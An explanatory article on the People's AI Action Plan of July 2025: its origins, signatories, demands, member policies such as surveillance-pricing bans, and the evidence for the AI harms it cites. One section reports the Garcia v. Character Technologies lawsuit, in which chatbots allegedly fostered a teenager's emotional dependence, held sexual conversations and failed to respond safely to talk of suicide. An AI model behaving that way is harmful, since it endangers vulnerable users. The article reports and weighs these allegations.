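# The People's AI Action Plan of July 2025: what it demands and how it frames the harms of AI

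## What is the People's AI Action Plan, and what does its text say?

The People's AI Action Plan is a joint statement about how the United States should govern artificial intelligence. More than 90 labour, consumer, civil rights, environmental and technology groups published it on 22 July 2025, one day before the Trump administration released its own policy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the White House plan). The signatories want federal AI policy to put workers, communities and the general public ahead of large technology companies. The statement is three paragraphs long, about 140 words, and most of the argument is in a longer press release published the same day.

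### How it came about

On 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He had already revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. The new order required officials to find and undo any measures taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of a new policy, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave three White House advisers (for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security) 180 days to write an action plan for reaching that goal. The deadline was public, so opponents could prepare for it.

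The White House then asked for comments on what the plan should contain and received over 10,000 by the 15 March deadline (White House, 2025). In its response, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, complained of 781 AI-related bills in the states. It proposed that companies joining a voluntary partnership with the federal government get relief from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. This is a form of preemption, in which federal action overrides state laws or stops states from making them. Google wanted the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

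The coalition's press release calls these submissions a "wishlist", which seems fair for the two companies. But anyone could comment, and most of those who did were private individuals. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, counted only some 755 comments from organisations of any kind. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper on the consultation (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), found the private sector broadly in favour of light regulation but "far from monolithic". The coalition's complaint is stronger if it is about whom the White House heeded. Commenters often asked for a federal privacy law, guidance on copyright and guardrails on high-risk uses, and the IAPP's analysts found none of the three in the White House plan.

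Meanwhile, Congress was also considering the relief from state law that the companies wanted. Republicans wrote a state AI moratorium, a ten-year bar on state regulation of AI, into their budget bill. Under the Senate version, states would have had to choose between enforcing their AI laws and taking federal broadband funds from a $42 billion programme. The Senate Commerce Committee describes the provision this way in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release that presents the case of Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a leading opponent of the measure. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). It also had the support of Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, the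 president's advisers on science and on AI, whose offices were then responsible for the action plan.

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Senator Ted Cruz, its sponsor, tried to save it by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, on a five-year version that exempted certain state laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the deal collapsed during the voting session, after which Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

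J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group that signed the statement, concluded in the press release that the public wanted "no more handouts". The moratorium had become impossible to defend in public, but senators agreed with the coalition less than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to strike his own measure once it was lost, and the only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed Trump's wider budget bill, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Governors and attorneys general had their own powers to protect, a different motive from distrust of the AI industry. The White House plan revived part of the moratorium through federal funding decisions, and Trump returned to the subject in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register,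 2025).

### Organisers and signatories

The coalition launched its statement three weeks after the Senate vote. The main organiser was the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York. Matt O'Brien and Ali Swenson of the Associated Press wrote that it "helped lead the effort" in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (2025). Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-director, described a more collective effort on the podcast *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (Hendrix, 2025). In the extract on the institute's website, she recalls that several organisations read the "tea leaves" about the coming White House plan and "co-convened" a group around an alternative.

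The signatories are a mixed company. The membership list that the AI Now Institute printed with the press release includes:

- unions, among them the teachers' union AFT, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America East
- consumer and privacy groups such as Public Citizen and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)
- opponents of monopoly, such as the Open Markets Institute
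- civil rights and disability organisations, such as Color Of Change and New Disabled South
- environmental groups, from Friends of the Earth down to Memphis Community Against Pollution
- research outfits, investor networks, a mothers' campaign against addictive media and a digital humanities laboratory at Emory University

One of the country's largest unions therefore counts as much toward the total as a university lab. The list includes no building trades unions, although their members build data centres, and it does not include the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. It also includes no group that works chiefly on catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes very large harm through misuse or loss of human control.

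Counts of the signatories vary. The press release gives "90+", the Associated Press reported 95, and the printed list contains 88 names. The list is evidently incomplete, since it omits National Nurses United, whose president speaks for the coalition in the press release, and the Open Technology Institute, whose parent organisation announced its signature on launch day in New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025). More groups joined quickly. PBS's *Trump reveals AI action plan shaped by his tech supporters* reported "more than 100" the day after the launch, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, gives "130+".

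### The statement, line by line

The People's AI Action Plan opens by stating that American AI "must deliver first and foremost for the American people". Hardly anyone in Washington would object, and Executive Order 14179 similarly promises "a brighter future for all Americans". The dispute is over who decides what delivering means. In the next sentence, the signatories argue that "Big Tech and Big Oil lobbyists" should not "write the rules for AI and our economy" at the expense of freedom, equality, the well-being of workers and families, and air and water.

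The technology half of that charge is easy to document. Eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in 2025 by the time the White House plan appeared, $13.8 million of it from Meta, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI action plan raises concerns over people's rights*. This spending shows an effort to shape the rules, though not that the companies wrote them. The oil half has much less evidence behind it. Oil companies appear once in the statement and nowhere in the press release's background section, where the culprits are technology firms, venture capital and the defence technology industry. The link is presumably electricity, since Trump had paired AI's demand for power with a push for more gas and coal, as O'Brien and Swenson reported. That gives fossil fuel companies a reason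 to welcome data centres, but it doesn't show that their lobbyists were writing AI policy.

The same sentence ends with the factual claim that freedom, equality, well-being, air and water are all "affected by the unrestrained and unaccountable roll-out of AI". The claim is in the present tense, so it is about present-day harms, meaning injuries that AI systems, or the building of them, already cause, such as a wrongly refused benefit or polluted air. The signatories cite no evidence for it in the statement.

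The statement then lists what Americans need: "good, stable jobs, functioning public institutions, safe online spaces for children", and energy that is clean, affordable, safe and reliable. The list reflects the coalition's membership, with something for the unions, the parents and the environmentalists. A reader could accept every item without holding any view about AI. The statement does not rank these goods, which makes it hard to apply when two of them conflict, for instance when the cheapest reliable power for a town with a new data centre comes from a gas turbine.

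The People's AI Action Plan has a separate list of demands for the economy: "robust innovation, a level playing field for all, and relief from the tech monopolies". The list starts with innovation, so this is not a call to stop AI, though some signatories, such as Stop Gen AI, might prefer one. The demand for relief from monopolies is the closest the statement gets to a policy, because such relief normally means antitrust enforcement or rules that force a dominant firm to deal fairly with rivals. But it mentions no specific company or remedy.

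The statement closes with four goals for a People's AI Action Plan: "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". It defines none of them. "Security" is the most ambiguous, because the White House mostly uses the word to mean national security, but after a paragraph on jobs and energy it could just as well mean a steady income or safety from harm.

The plan is probably this vague partly because so many groups had to agree on it. For example, it leaves out copyright, which nearly all the individuals who answered the White House consultation raised, according to the IAPP. The coalition includes a guild of professional writers, whose work AI companies might want as training data, and Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that defends a right to "read and learn" that extends to AI training. It would be hard to write a sentence on copyright that both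 could sign.

### What only the press release contains

The press release reproduces the statement under the heading "Mission" and adds a much more combative background section. There the coalition says that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected "must drive the decision-making processes" about where and how institutions use AI, including the decision that "some AI technologies are never used at all". It also charges that the White House plan was "designed to create a false choice between safety and innovation".

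The press release is the proper source for both passages, since neither is part of the statement. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site that quoted the coalition's website at length on launch day, reproduced the paragraphs about lobbyists, jobs and monopolies but not these two. A right for affected people to refuse a technology outright goes well beyond anything in the 140-word statement, so an organisation that endorsed the statement did not endorse a veto by doing so. New America's notice that its institute had signed, for example, mentions the four goals but not this right.

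The background section is also looser with facts. The People's AI Action Plan calls Executive Order 14179 "a massive handout to the tech industry", but the order contains no subsidy or tax break. Companies stood to gain freedom from rules. The "false choice" between safety and innovation is the coalition's interpretation, as the order sets out no such choice explicitly. The order uses the word "safe" only when it cites the title of the Biden order that Trump had revoked, which critics may find revealing. The claim that AI systems are "overwhelmingly" used in coercive settings such as immigration and policing cannot be right as a count of uses, since more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT by March 2025, according to OpenAI.

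### No commitments of its own

Neither the statement nor the press release contains a bill, a numerical target or a deadline for government action. The press release says that the "concrete pathways" "will live in the collective work of the many organizations that endorse this effort" and will differ by issue and sector. The website pointed readers to campaigns and reports by individual members, a dozen of which Common Dreams named. The Open Markets Institute, a signatory, issued its own release, *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*, and attached proposals for splitting up dominant AI firms.

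This arrangement let a very broad group issue a statement quickly. It also means that nobody can check whether the plan succeeded, and that one signatory's proposal doesn't commit the others. The White House plan had no force of law either, as the IAPP's analysts point out, but it assigned tasks to named federal agencies.

### A verdict before publication

The coalition's members condemned the White House AI Action Plan without having seen it. On 22 July, the day before it was due out, Myers West and her co-director Amba Kak declared that the plan "is written by Big Tech interests". Branch called the administration's "latest AI directive" a billion-dollar giveaway. Kak was more careful on a call with reporters, saying the coalition expected the plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth".

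They could draw on press leaks, which had correctly reported that the White House plan would cut environmental requirements for data centres and that executive orders on infrastructure, technology exports and "woke" AI would accompany it. On the day of publication, EPIC also found elements of the defeated moratorium in the White House plan (*Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, 2025).

Other signatories were less sweeping than the press release after reading Trump's plan. Public Knowledge, in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, called several of its policies "critically important", including research on interpreting and controlling AI systems and support for openly available models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, in a comment in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, saw "some positive elements" but judged the plan "highly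 unbalanced", with too much about promoting AI and too little about how it could hurt people.

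## Which concrete policies stand behind the general demands?

The coalition's website linked nearly fifty entries by signatories, including reports, campaigns and policy proposals. They fall into four rough groups, according to whom the policies would protect:

- workers, patients and pupils, through limits on surveillance at work, staffing guarantees in hospitals and a ban on replacing public school teachers with AI
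- consumers and competitors, through a ban on personalised prices and the separation of dominant technology firms into smaller ones
- people whom automated systems judge, such as insurance claimants, through bans on some kinds of scoring and a right to override a machine's decision
- communities near data centres, through pauses on construction, cuts to tax breaks and public figures for water and power use

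### The AI Now Institute's roadmap

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) makes the fullest proposal, which touches on all four groups. The AI Now Institute published it seven weeks before the statement. Staff from more than a dozen organisations in the coalition, including Public Citizen and National Nurses United, contributed or commented, so it is the nearest thing the coalition has to a common programme.

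Its core is a "zero-trust" agenda, named after the computer-security practice of treating every user of a network as a possible intruder. The institute and two other future signatories first set out this agenda in Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023). Its three principles are that officials should vigorously enforce existing law, legislators should write simple prohibitions, and companies should have to prove that their systems are not harmful.

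Laws against discrimination, fraud and monopoly already apply to companies that use AI, but enforcing them requires agencies that can examine AI systems. In January 2025 the AI Now Institute knew of only two federal agencies with that ability, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and both have since lost many of their technical staff. That makes state action and new prohibitions more important.

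The prohibitions are what these groups call bright-line rules, meaning flat bans on a practice as opposed to duties to assess or audit it. The roadmap's examples would forbid the use of AI to:

- detect emotions
- score or rank people by their social behaviour or predicted characteristics
- set prices or wages from surveillance data
- deny health insurance claims
- replace public school teachers
- make sexually explicit or election-related deepfakes (realistic fake images)

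A further ban would stop the sale of surveillance data about workers to outside vendors.

The 2023 list included predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces and fully automated hiring and firing, none of which appears among the 2025 examples. The institute has probably not given up on these. The newer list fits the roadmap's advice to campaign on people's "most urgent material conditions", but it is an odd match for a press release that singles out immigration and policing as the areas where AI does the most harm.

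The 2023 framework models its burden of proof on drug approval. A drug company must show a regulator that its product is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it, and only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. Accountable Tech and its partners say they are not necessarily asking for an "FDA for AI". The comparison is hardest to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot has so many uses that no company could prove it harmless in all of them. The three groups accept that a general language model needs different tests from a hiring filter, but they do not specify those tests.

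The roadmap turns this principle into duties at each stage of a system's life. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build products, would have to publish detailed information about their training data. Every company along the supply chain would document how it had reduced risks and disclose any it could not address. Applications would need testing before release, and independent outsiders would get access throughout. Operators of power grids, nuclear facilities and weapons could not use foundation models until the models had passed traditional safety engineering tests. The institute insists on covering model developers because the industry has lobbied to put all the duties on the companies that build the final product, which often lack the information to comply.

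One of these duties makes the press release's most radical demand, that affected people should be able to rule out a technology, somewhat more concrete. The AI Now Institute proposes councils of people affected by a system, which would "have a say in whether a system is used at all". A say is weaker than a veto, and the institute does not explain who would sit on a council or what would happen if its members disagreed.

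Under the proposed remedies, a company that trained a model on unlawfully obtained data would have to delete both the data and the model. The FTC developed this remedy during the first Trump administration and has already used it against Everalbum, a photo storage company, and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. Ordering the deletion of a model that thousands of other businesses depend on would be a much bigger step. The institute would also restrict companies from collecting data for one purpose and using it for another. Its example is Amazon, which kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant to improve its AI models. Repeat offenders would lose the right to sell AI to the government.

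### Why bans and not audits?

The usual alternative to a ban is to let companies use a system as long as somebody checks it. The AI Now Institute argues that such schemes have tended to strengthen the largest firms, and that they only work if regulators have the staff to enforce them. Accountable Tech and its partners add that the paperwork overburdens small businesses. The institute also believes that safeguards cannot prevent some harms. For example, an audit might show that an emotion detector works equally well on every group of employees, but it would not settle whether an employer should be reading their faces.

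These groups support some audits. The 2023 framework requires annual assessments of civil rights and privacy with independent audits, and the roadmap calls for third-party testing. The groups object to audits that replace rules, especially those that a company carries out itself or pays a contractor to do.

Only some of the bans are easy to administer. Anyone can see whether a school has replaced its teachers, but people outside a retailer can't see whether its software used a shopper's browsing history to set a price. A regulator enforcing that ban needs much the same access and expertise as an auditor.

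### Competition

The statement's demand for "relief from the tech monopolies" has a detailed plan behind it. The Open Markets Institute contributed *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, which it wrote with Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The problem it addresses is that a few companies rent out the computing power that AI developers need while also owning or funding developers themselves. The two organisations want regulators to:

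- block mergers by dominant firms and break up existing exclusive partnerships
- impose structural separation, which stops the owner of essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that depend on it
- make dominant firms offer computing power and other key inputs on non-discriminatory terms
- require data portability and interoperability, so that customers can take their data and switch to another provider

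Accountable Tech points out that structural separation has a long history in American railways, banking and telecommunications. The AI Now Institute has drafted the most severe version, which would make the large technology companies give up their cloud computing businesses and would bar chip designers from investing in AI developers.

These measures address the complaint about monopoly, but it's less clear that they would help with the coalition's other complaints. Ten competing vendors can sell a hospital a bad staffing tool as easily as three can. Accountable Tech and its partners link the two by saying that the giants rush out unsafe products to be first. But companies with more rivals could just as well rush more.

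### Hospitals and data centres

National Nurses United has relied more on contracts than on legislation. After surveying its members in 2024, the union reported that AI undermined nurses' clinical judgement and threatened patients' safety. It then issued a *Nurses' and Patients' Bill of Rights*, which the AI Now Institute describes as guiding principles for the just and safe use of AI in health care. These principles don't bind employers, so the union's affiliates have bargained for specific commitments, which cover one employer at a time but don't depend on a legislature. Nurses at the University of Southern California's hospitals secured promises that AI would not replace them and that their judgement would be central to decisions about care. At Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, nurses stopped the company from introducing software that underestimated how sick patients were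 and how many nurses they needed. Kaiser also had to set up a committee to oversee the system.

The demands about data centres are more confrontational. In October 2024, Citizens Action Coalition, a signatory from Indiana, called for a moratorium on new data centres for the largest cloud companies, citing the resources they use and their costs to local people. The AI Now Institute supports stopping or slowing construction until protections are in place. It wants operators to report their water and energy use every quarter and to sign long contracts with minimum payments, so that other customers don't pay for new power plants. It also wants states to repeal or cap tax breaks for data centres. Some local governments had already acted by the time of the roadmap, including two counties in the Atlanta area that had temporarily paused new projects.

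The proposed pause is conditional, but one condition is very hard to meet. New data centres would have to run on new renewable power from the same grid, and officials would reject any expansion of fossil fuels or nuclear energy to supply them. The statement's wording on energy is looser, and a supporter of nuclear power could endorse it. The institute's version could amount to a long moratorium for a very large site.

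### Surveillance prices and wages: from slogan to law

The campaign against surveillance prices and wages is the clearest case of a signatory's demand becoming law. These are prices or pay that software sets for each individual from personal data. A company gathers the data from its own apps, workplace monitoring or data brokers. Software then looks for patterns and infers the most a shopper would pay or the least a worker would accept, and the company sets the price or wage accordingly. In ordinary dynamic pricing, prices change over time with demand, not with the buyer's identity.

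New York's city council cited an investigation into Target's app, where the price of a television changed by $100 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in the car park. Many of the companies under suspicion deny the practice, according to Kim (2026) in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. On wages, NELP's *To Make New York More Affordable* says that nurses who find shifts through apps report that their pay depends on auctions won by the lowest bid.

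The proposal for a ban predates the statement by five months. The AI Now Institute published *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (2025) jointly with twelve other organisations and two law professors, and seven of the thirteen organisations are on the coalition's printed list. The paper urges states to ban surveillance pricing and wage-setting outright, so that nobody would have to prove that a company had market power, harmed competition or discriminated against a protected group. Companies could still offer openly advertised discounts, pay cost-of-living increases and adjust prices to market conditions or the cost of serving a customer. The ban would cover independent contractors as well as employees. State attorneys general could enforce it, and individuals could sue for damages fixed by statute.

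If a state allows exceptions, the business must prove that one applies. A shopper who finds that she paid more than her neighbour for the same groceries cannot show that the difference had no legitimate reason, because the shop holds the data and the algorithm. Under the proposal, the shop would have to show that the difference had a legitimate reason, such as the cost of delivery. The shopper would still need grounds for believing that the shop used her personal data.

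Legislators in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois introduced bills in early 2025. Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) counted 51 bills on pricing software in 24 states in the first seven months of that year, against 10 in all of 2024, though most concerned software that sets rents. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar announced a federal ban on surveillance prices and wages on 23 July 2025, the day after the coalition's launch. By late 2026 the main results were these:

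| Place | Outcome | What the measure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Governor signed it by May 2026 | Grocery prices |
| Colorado | Governor vetoed it in 2026 | Prices and wages |
| New Jersey | Governor signed it on 23 July 2026 | Grocery prices |
| New York State | Legislature passed it in June 2026 and sent it to the governor | Prices online and in stores, with exceptions |
| California | Both houses passed it, but it missed a final vote on 31 August 2026 | Retail prices |
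| Seattle | Became law in October 2026 | Prices |
| New York City | Council passed it 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026 | Prices online and in stores |

Sources disagree on how many states have banned surveillance pricing. In June, Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* reported that New York was about to become the third state with a ban. At that point, New Jersey's governor had not yet signed a ban. In August, Lee A. Hepner, a lawyer for the American Economic Liberties Project, which signed the plan, told a Senate subcommittee that no ban had yet become law (*Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*, 2026). He dismissed Maryland's statute as one that "only purports to address surveillance pricing", and he either overlooked New Jersey's or did not think it qualified. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes a law that covers data from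 in-store cameras and sensors as well as from the web.

California's bill came closest to the coalition's model. TechEquity, another signatory, co-sponsored it. The California State Assembly's *AB 2564* (2026) makes only two exceptions, for differences in cost and for discounts with published criteria that are open to everyone who meets them. The Assembly passed the bill 42 to 21 and the Senate passed an amended version 22 to 14, but the session ended before the Assembly held the required vote on the changes. Some news reports said the bill had passed because both chambers had voted for it, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*.

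New York City's ban on surveillance pricing allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts genuine discounts and loyalty programmes. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, quotes a Consumer Reports analyst who expects some companies to change their pricing nationwide to match the ban.

So far, legislators have enacted laws on surveillance prices but not on surveillance wages, the other half of the original 2025 proposal. The coalition behind the proposal thought the evidence for surveillance wages was stronger and considered them more harmful, because leaving a job is harder than leaving a shop. Colorado's bill is the only one in the table that covered wages, and the governor vetoed it. The two state laws in the table apply to groceries, presumably because voters notice food prices more readily than other people's pay.

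### Do bans also block good uses?

The main argument against bright-line bans is that they stop beneficial uses of a technology along with harmful ones. On pricing, companies have repeatedly warned that bans would end discounts and loyalty schemes. This warning has a serious economic basis, because a seller who knows that one customer is poor, or about to leave for a competitor, may offer that customer a lower price. Hepner himself cites research by the economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou in which firms use personalised prices to win customers from their rivals.

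Hepner responds by proposing narrow exceptions. A student discount or a loyalty reward remains legal if the company advertises it and applies the same terms to everyone who qualifies. He opposes a general exception for "lower prices" because a company could then raise its standard price and call every personal price a discount. He also argues that when everyone pays the same price, the shoppers who can least afford it keep the price down for everyone else, and that this protection disappears once a seller can identify them.

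This answers the claim about loyalty cards, but it does not protect a private offer to a customer who would otherwise go without, and a ban would leave that customer worse off. The harm is probably small for groceries, where a shop can publish its discounts.

The answer is weaker for other items on the AI Now Institute's list, because the roadmap gives no exceptions for them. A flat ban on emotion detection would cover software that helps autistic people read faces, and a ban on election-related deepfakes could also cover obvious satire. The ban on using AI to deny health insurance claims is better designed, because insurers could still use AI to approve them.

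### Is this one programme?

The signatories disagree about the technology. Stop Gen AI opposes generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The AI Now Institute wants to reject "the current paradigm of large-scale AI" but would keep public funding for other kinds of research. National Nurses United objects to untested systems and cost-cutting, but its president said in the AI Now Institute's press release, "We support AI when it is used to improve our ability to care". The Service Employees International Union also signed the statement, and a local branch in Pennsylvania negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state government's use of generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with abolishing it.

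The coalition presents the variety of its members' policies as deliberate, though critics could object that a statement all of these groups can sign demands nothing definite. The press release describes different policies for labour, climate and immigration, and Myers West spoke of "alternative paths" on the podcast about Trump's plan. In a launch-day post that Common Dreams reproduced, EPIC claimed that all of the 90-plus organisations had "concrete, actionable ideas".

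EPIC's claim is hard to support because the website had fewer than fifty entries, although some reports had several authors. But the members' best proposals are specific. The pricing ban defines what is illegal, who can sue and who must prove what, and legislators have enacted versions of it. Its supporters did not need ninety organisations to agree on the details, and a nurses' union, for example, has no particular reason to hold a position on cloud computing.

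The reply is weaker where the proposals conflict. The Open Markets Institute wants more companies to have access to computing power, while the Citizens Action Coalition wants to halt construction of the data centers that supply it. A legislator could reconcile the two by sharing existing capacity more fairly, but the smaller AI firms that the Open Markets Institute wants to help would then have to compete for a fixed supply. The success of the pricing campaign is also limited evidence of the statement's influence, because the proposal and the first state bills were public months before the coalition launched.

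## Which harms does it put first, and does the evidence support it?

The coalition names most of the present-day harms that concern it in the press release, not in the statement. Together the two texts mention:

- unsafe AI in schools, workplaces and hospitals and on children's screens (press release)
- violations of people's rights in immigration and policing (press release)
- damage to freedom, equality, families' well-being, air and water (statement)

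The statement's call for stable jobs and affordable energy also implies harm to employment and energy bills.

One argument connects these harms, although neither text sets it out in full. A company or public agency gains from using AI because software costs less than staff, or because people's data and attention are worth money. The patients or benefit claimants affected did not choose the system and usually can't refuse it. They are the ones harmed by its mistakes, so whoever installed it has little reason to fix the mistakes. A more accurate system would help, but the same company or agency would still decide where to use it and for what. The signatories therefore want to shift power to the people affected, as well as improve the technology. In the AI Now Institute's press release, Kak and Myers West say that AI is "used on us, not by us".

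A case supports this argument only if AI caused the injury, the victims had no real way to avoid it, and better technology alone would not have prevented it. Four cases that signatories have worked on meet these conditions to different degrees.

### Nurses who disagree with the software

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024. Half said their employers used algorithms to calculate patient acuity, meaning how sick patients are and how much nursing they need. Advisory Board (2024), a health care research firm, reports that 69% of these nurses said the computer's scores differed from their own assessments. The scores depend on nurses updating records in real time, which is hardest on a busy ward. Among all respondents, 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Based on the survey, National Nurses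 United called for an immediate pause on AI in health care.

The survey is too weak to support that claim. Its respondents belong to a union that was campaigning on the issue, and a difference between a nurse's assessment and a computer's doesn't show which was right or whether a patient was harmed. The union also reports that 40% of respondents said their employer had recently introduced new technology, but that figure includes "gadgets" and changes to health records that may not have involved AI.

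A hospital system's own check of such software was much more favorable. In early 2024, UCLA Health asked its nurses to score their patients and compared their scores with those from its acuity tool. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* reports that 140 of 1,210 surveys on general medical, surgical and children's wards showed a mismatch that needed review. The rates in intensive care and maternity were similar. UCLA Health was judging its own tool, and other hospitals may have worse ones.

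Both results could be true. If the score is wrong for one patient in nine, a nurse with five patients will see a wrong score about every other shift, and she could reasonably tell her union that the computer's scores don't match her judgement. The survey is good evidence that nurses often disagree with the software but weak evidence that it is dangerous. UCLA Health's experience supports the union on a different point, since the hospital used nurses' feedback to develop its tool.

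### 92 million people

The largest number in the signatories' work comes from *Inescapable AI* (De Liban, 2024), a November 2024 report by TechTonic Justice, a group that campaigns for low-income people. It concludes that AI decides some basic aspect of life for "essentially all 92 million" Americans with incomes below twice the federal poverty line. To reach this figure, the group looked at where governments, landlords, employers and schools use automated decisions and how many low-income people each use affects. For example, the report estimates that child welfare agencies use AI to judge the risk of neglect for at least 72,000 low-income children.

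This figure counts everyone exposed to the software, whether or not it harmed them, including people for whom it made the right decision and people who got a benefit faster because of it. TechTonic Justice also uses a deliberately broad definition of AI that includes decades-old algorithms. That makes sense for claimants, who don't care whether a neural network or a simple formula cut off their benefits. But it makes the total a poor guide to what newer AI has changed, and the total doesn't show whether human caseworkers would have made fewer mistakes.

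The evidence of harm comes from particular programmes. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. The case fits the coalition's argument very well, even though MiDAS was not sophisticated, because the people accused had no other agency to apply to and the state collected penalties from them. The Nation's *We All Hate AI* cites TechTonic Justice's explanation that governments adopt such systems to cut costs while claiming to ensure that only the "right" people get help. A more accurate system would have spared most of the victims in Michigan, though people would still have needed a quick way to appeal.

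### Gas turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis. It is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry nearby. The grid could not immediately supply enough electricity, so the company brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. Memphis Community Against Pollution, which signed the People's AI Action Plan, led the local opposition.

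The Southern Environmental Law Center, which worked with the opponents, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs it commissioned in spring 2025. Without measuring actual emissions, it estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That would probably make xAI the city's largest industrial source of these gases, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

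Air measurements are mixed. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they covered only two days and left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, told Time magazine that, based on satellite data, peak nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. Brief peaks don't show how much pollution residents breathed over a year, and neither set of results links any illness to the turbines. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 of the turbines.

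Residents had no way to refuse the turbines, and equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust was already on the market. The problem was that a company could start before it got its permit. This strongly supports the coalition's view of power, but the problem isn't specific to AI, since a steel mill with the same turbines would have polluted the same air. AI adds rapid growth in electricity demand. Data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025, while overall electricity use rose by 3%, according to International Energy Agency figures that Daly (2026) cites in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*.

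### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her lawyers came from the Tech Justice Law Project, which signed the plan, and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations with the service's chatbots. Garcia alleged that the company designed its product to make children emotionally dependent, that its chatbots had sexual conversations with her son, and that it lacked adequate safeguards when he wrote about suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

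In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbots caused Setzer's death. One case also can't show how common such harm is.

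The phrase "used on us" only loosely describes this case. Setzer chose to use the service, and the complaint is that the company designed it to be hard for a child to stop using. The remedy is also less radical than the coalition's argument suggests. Garcia relied on ordinary product liability law, and the company had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations by the end of November 2025, after her suit and others.

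### Jobs

The figures on employment are mixed. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month overall. Goldman saw AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but it also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled.

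Goldman's count could be wrong in either direction. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while one that quietly stops hiring junior staff never appears in the count. The decline is clearer in call centres, where employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that they caused it.

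So far, these numbers don't show mass unemployment from AI. They also don't measure how AI affects people who keep their jobs, such as through closer surveillance and less say over their work, which many of the signatories complain about most.

### Does talk of extinction help the industry?

The statement does not mention catastrophic risk. This could be because of who wrote it, but the AI Now Institute objects to the subject on principle. The institute makes that objection in its own roadmap, *Artificial Power*, but not in either of the coalition's texts.

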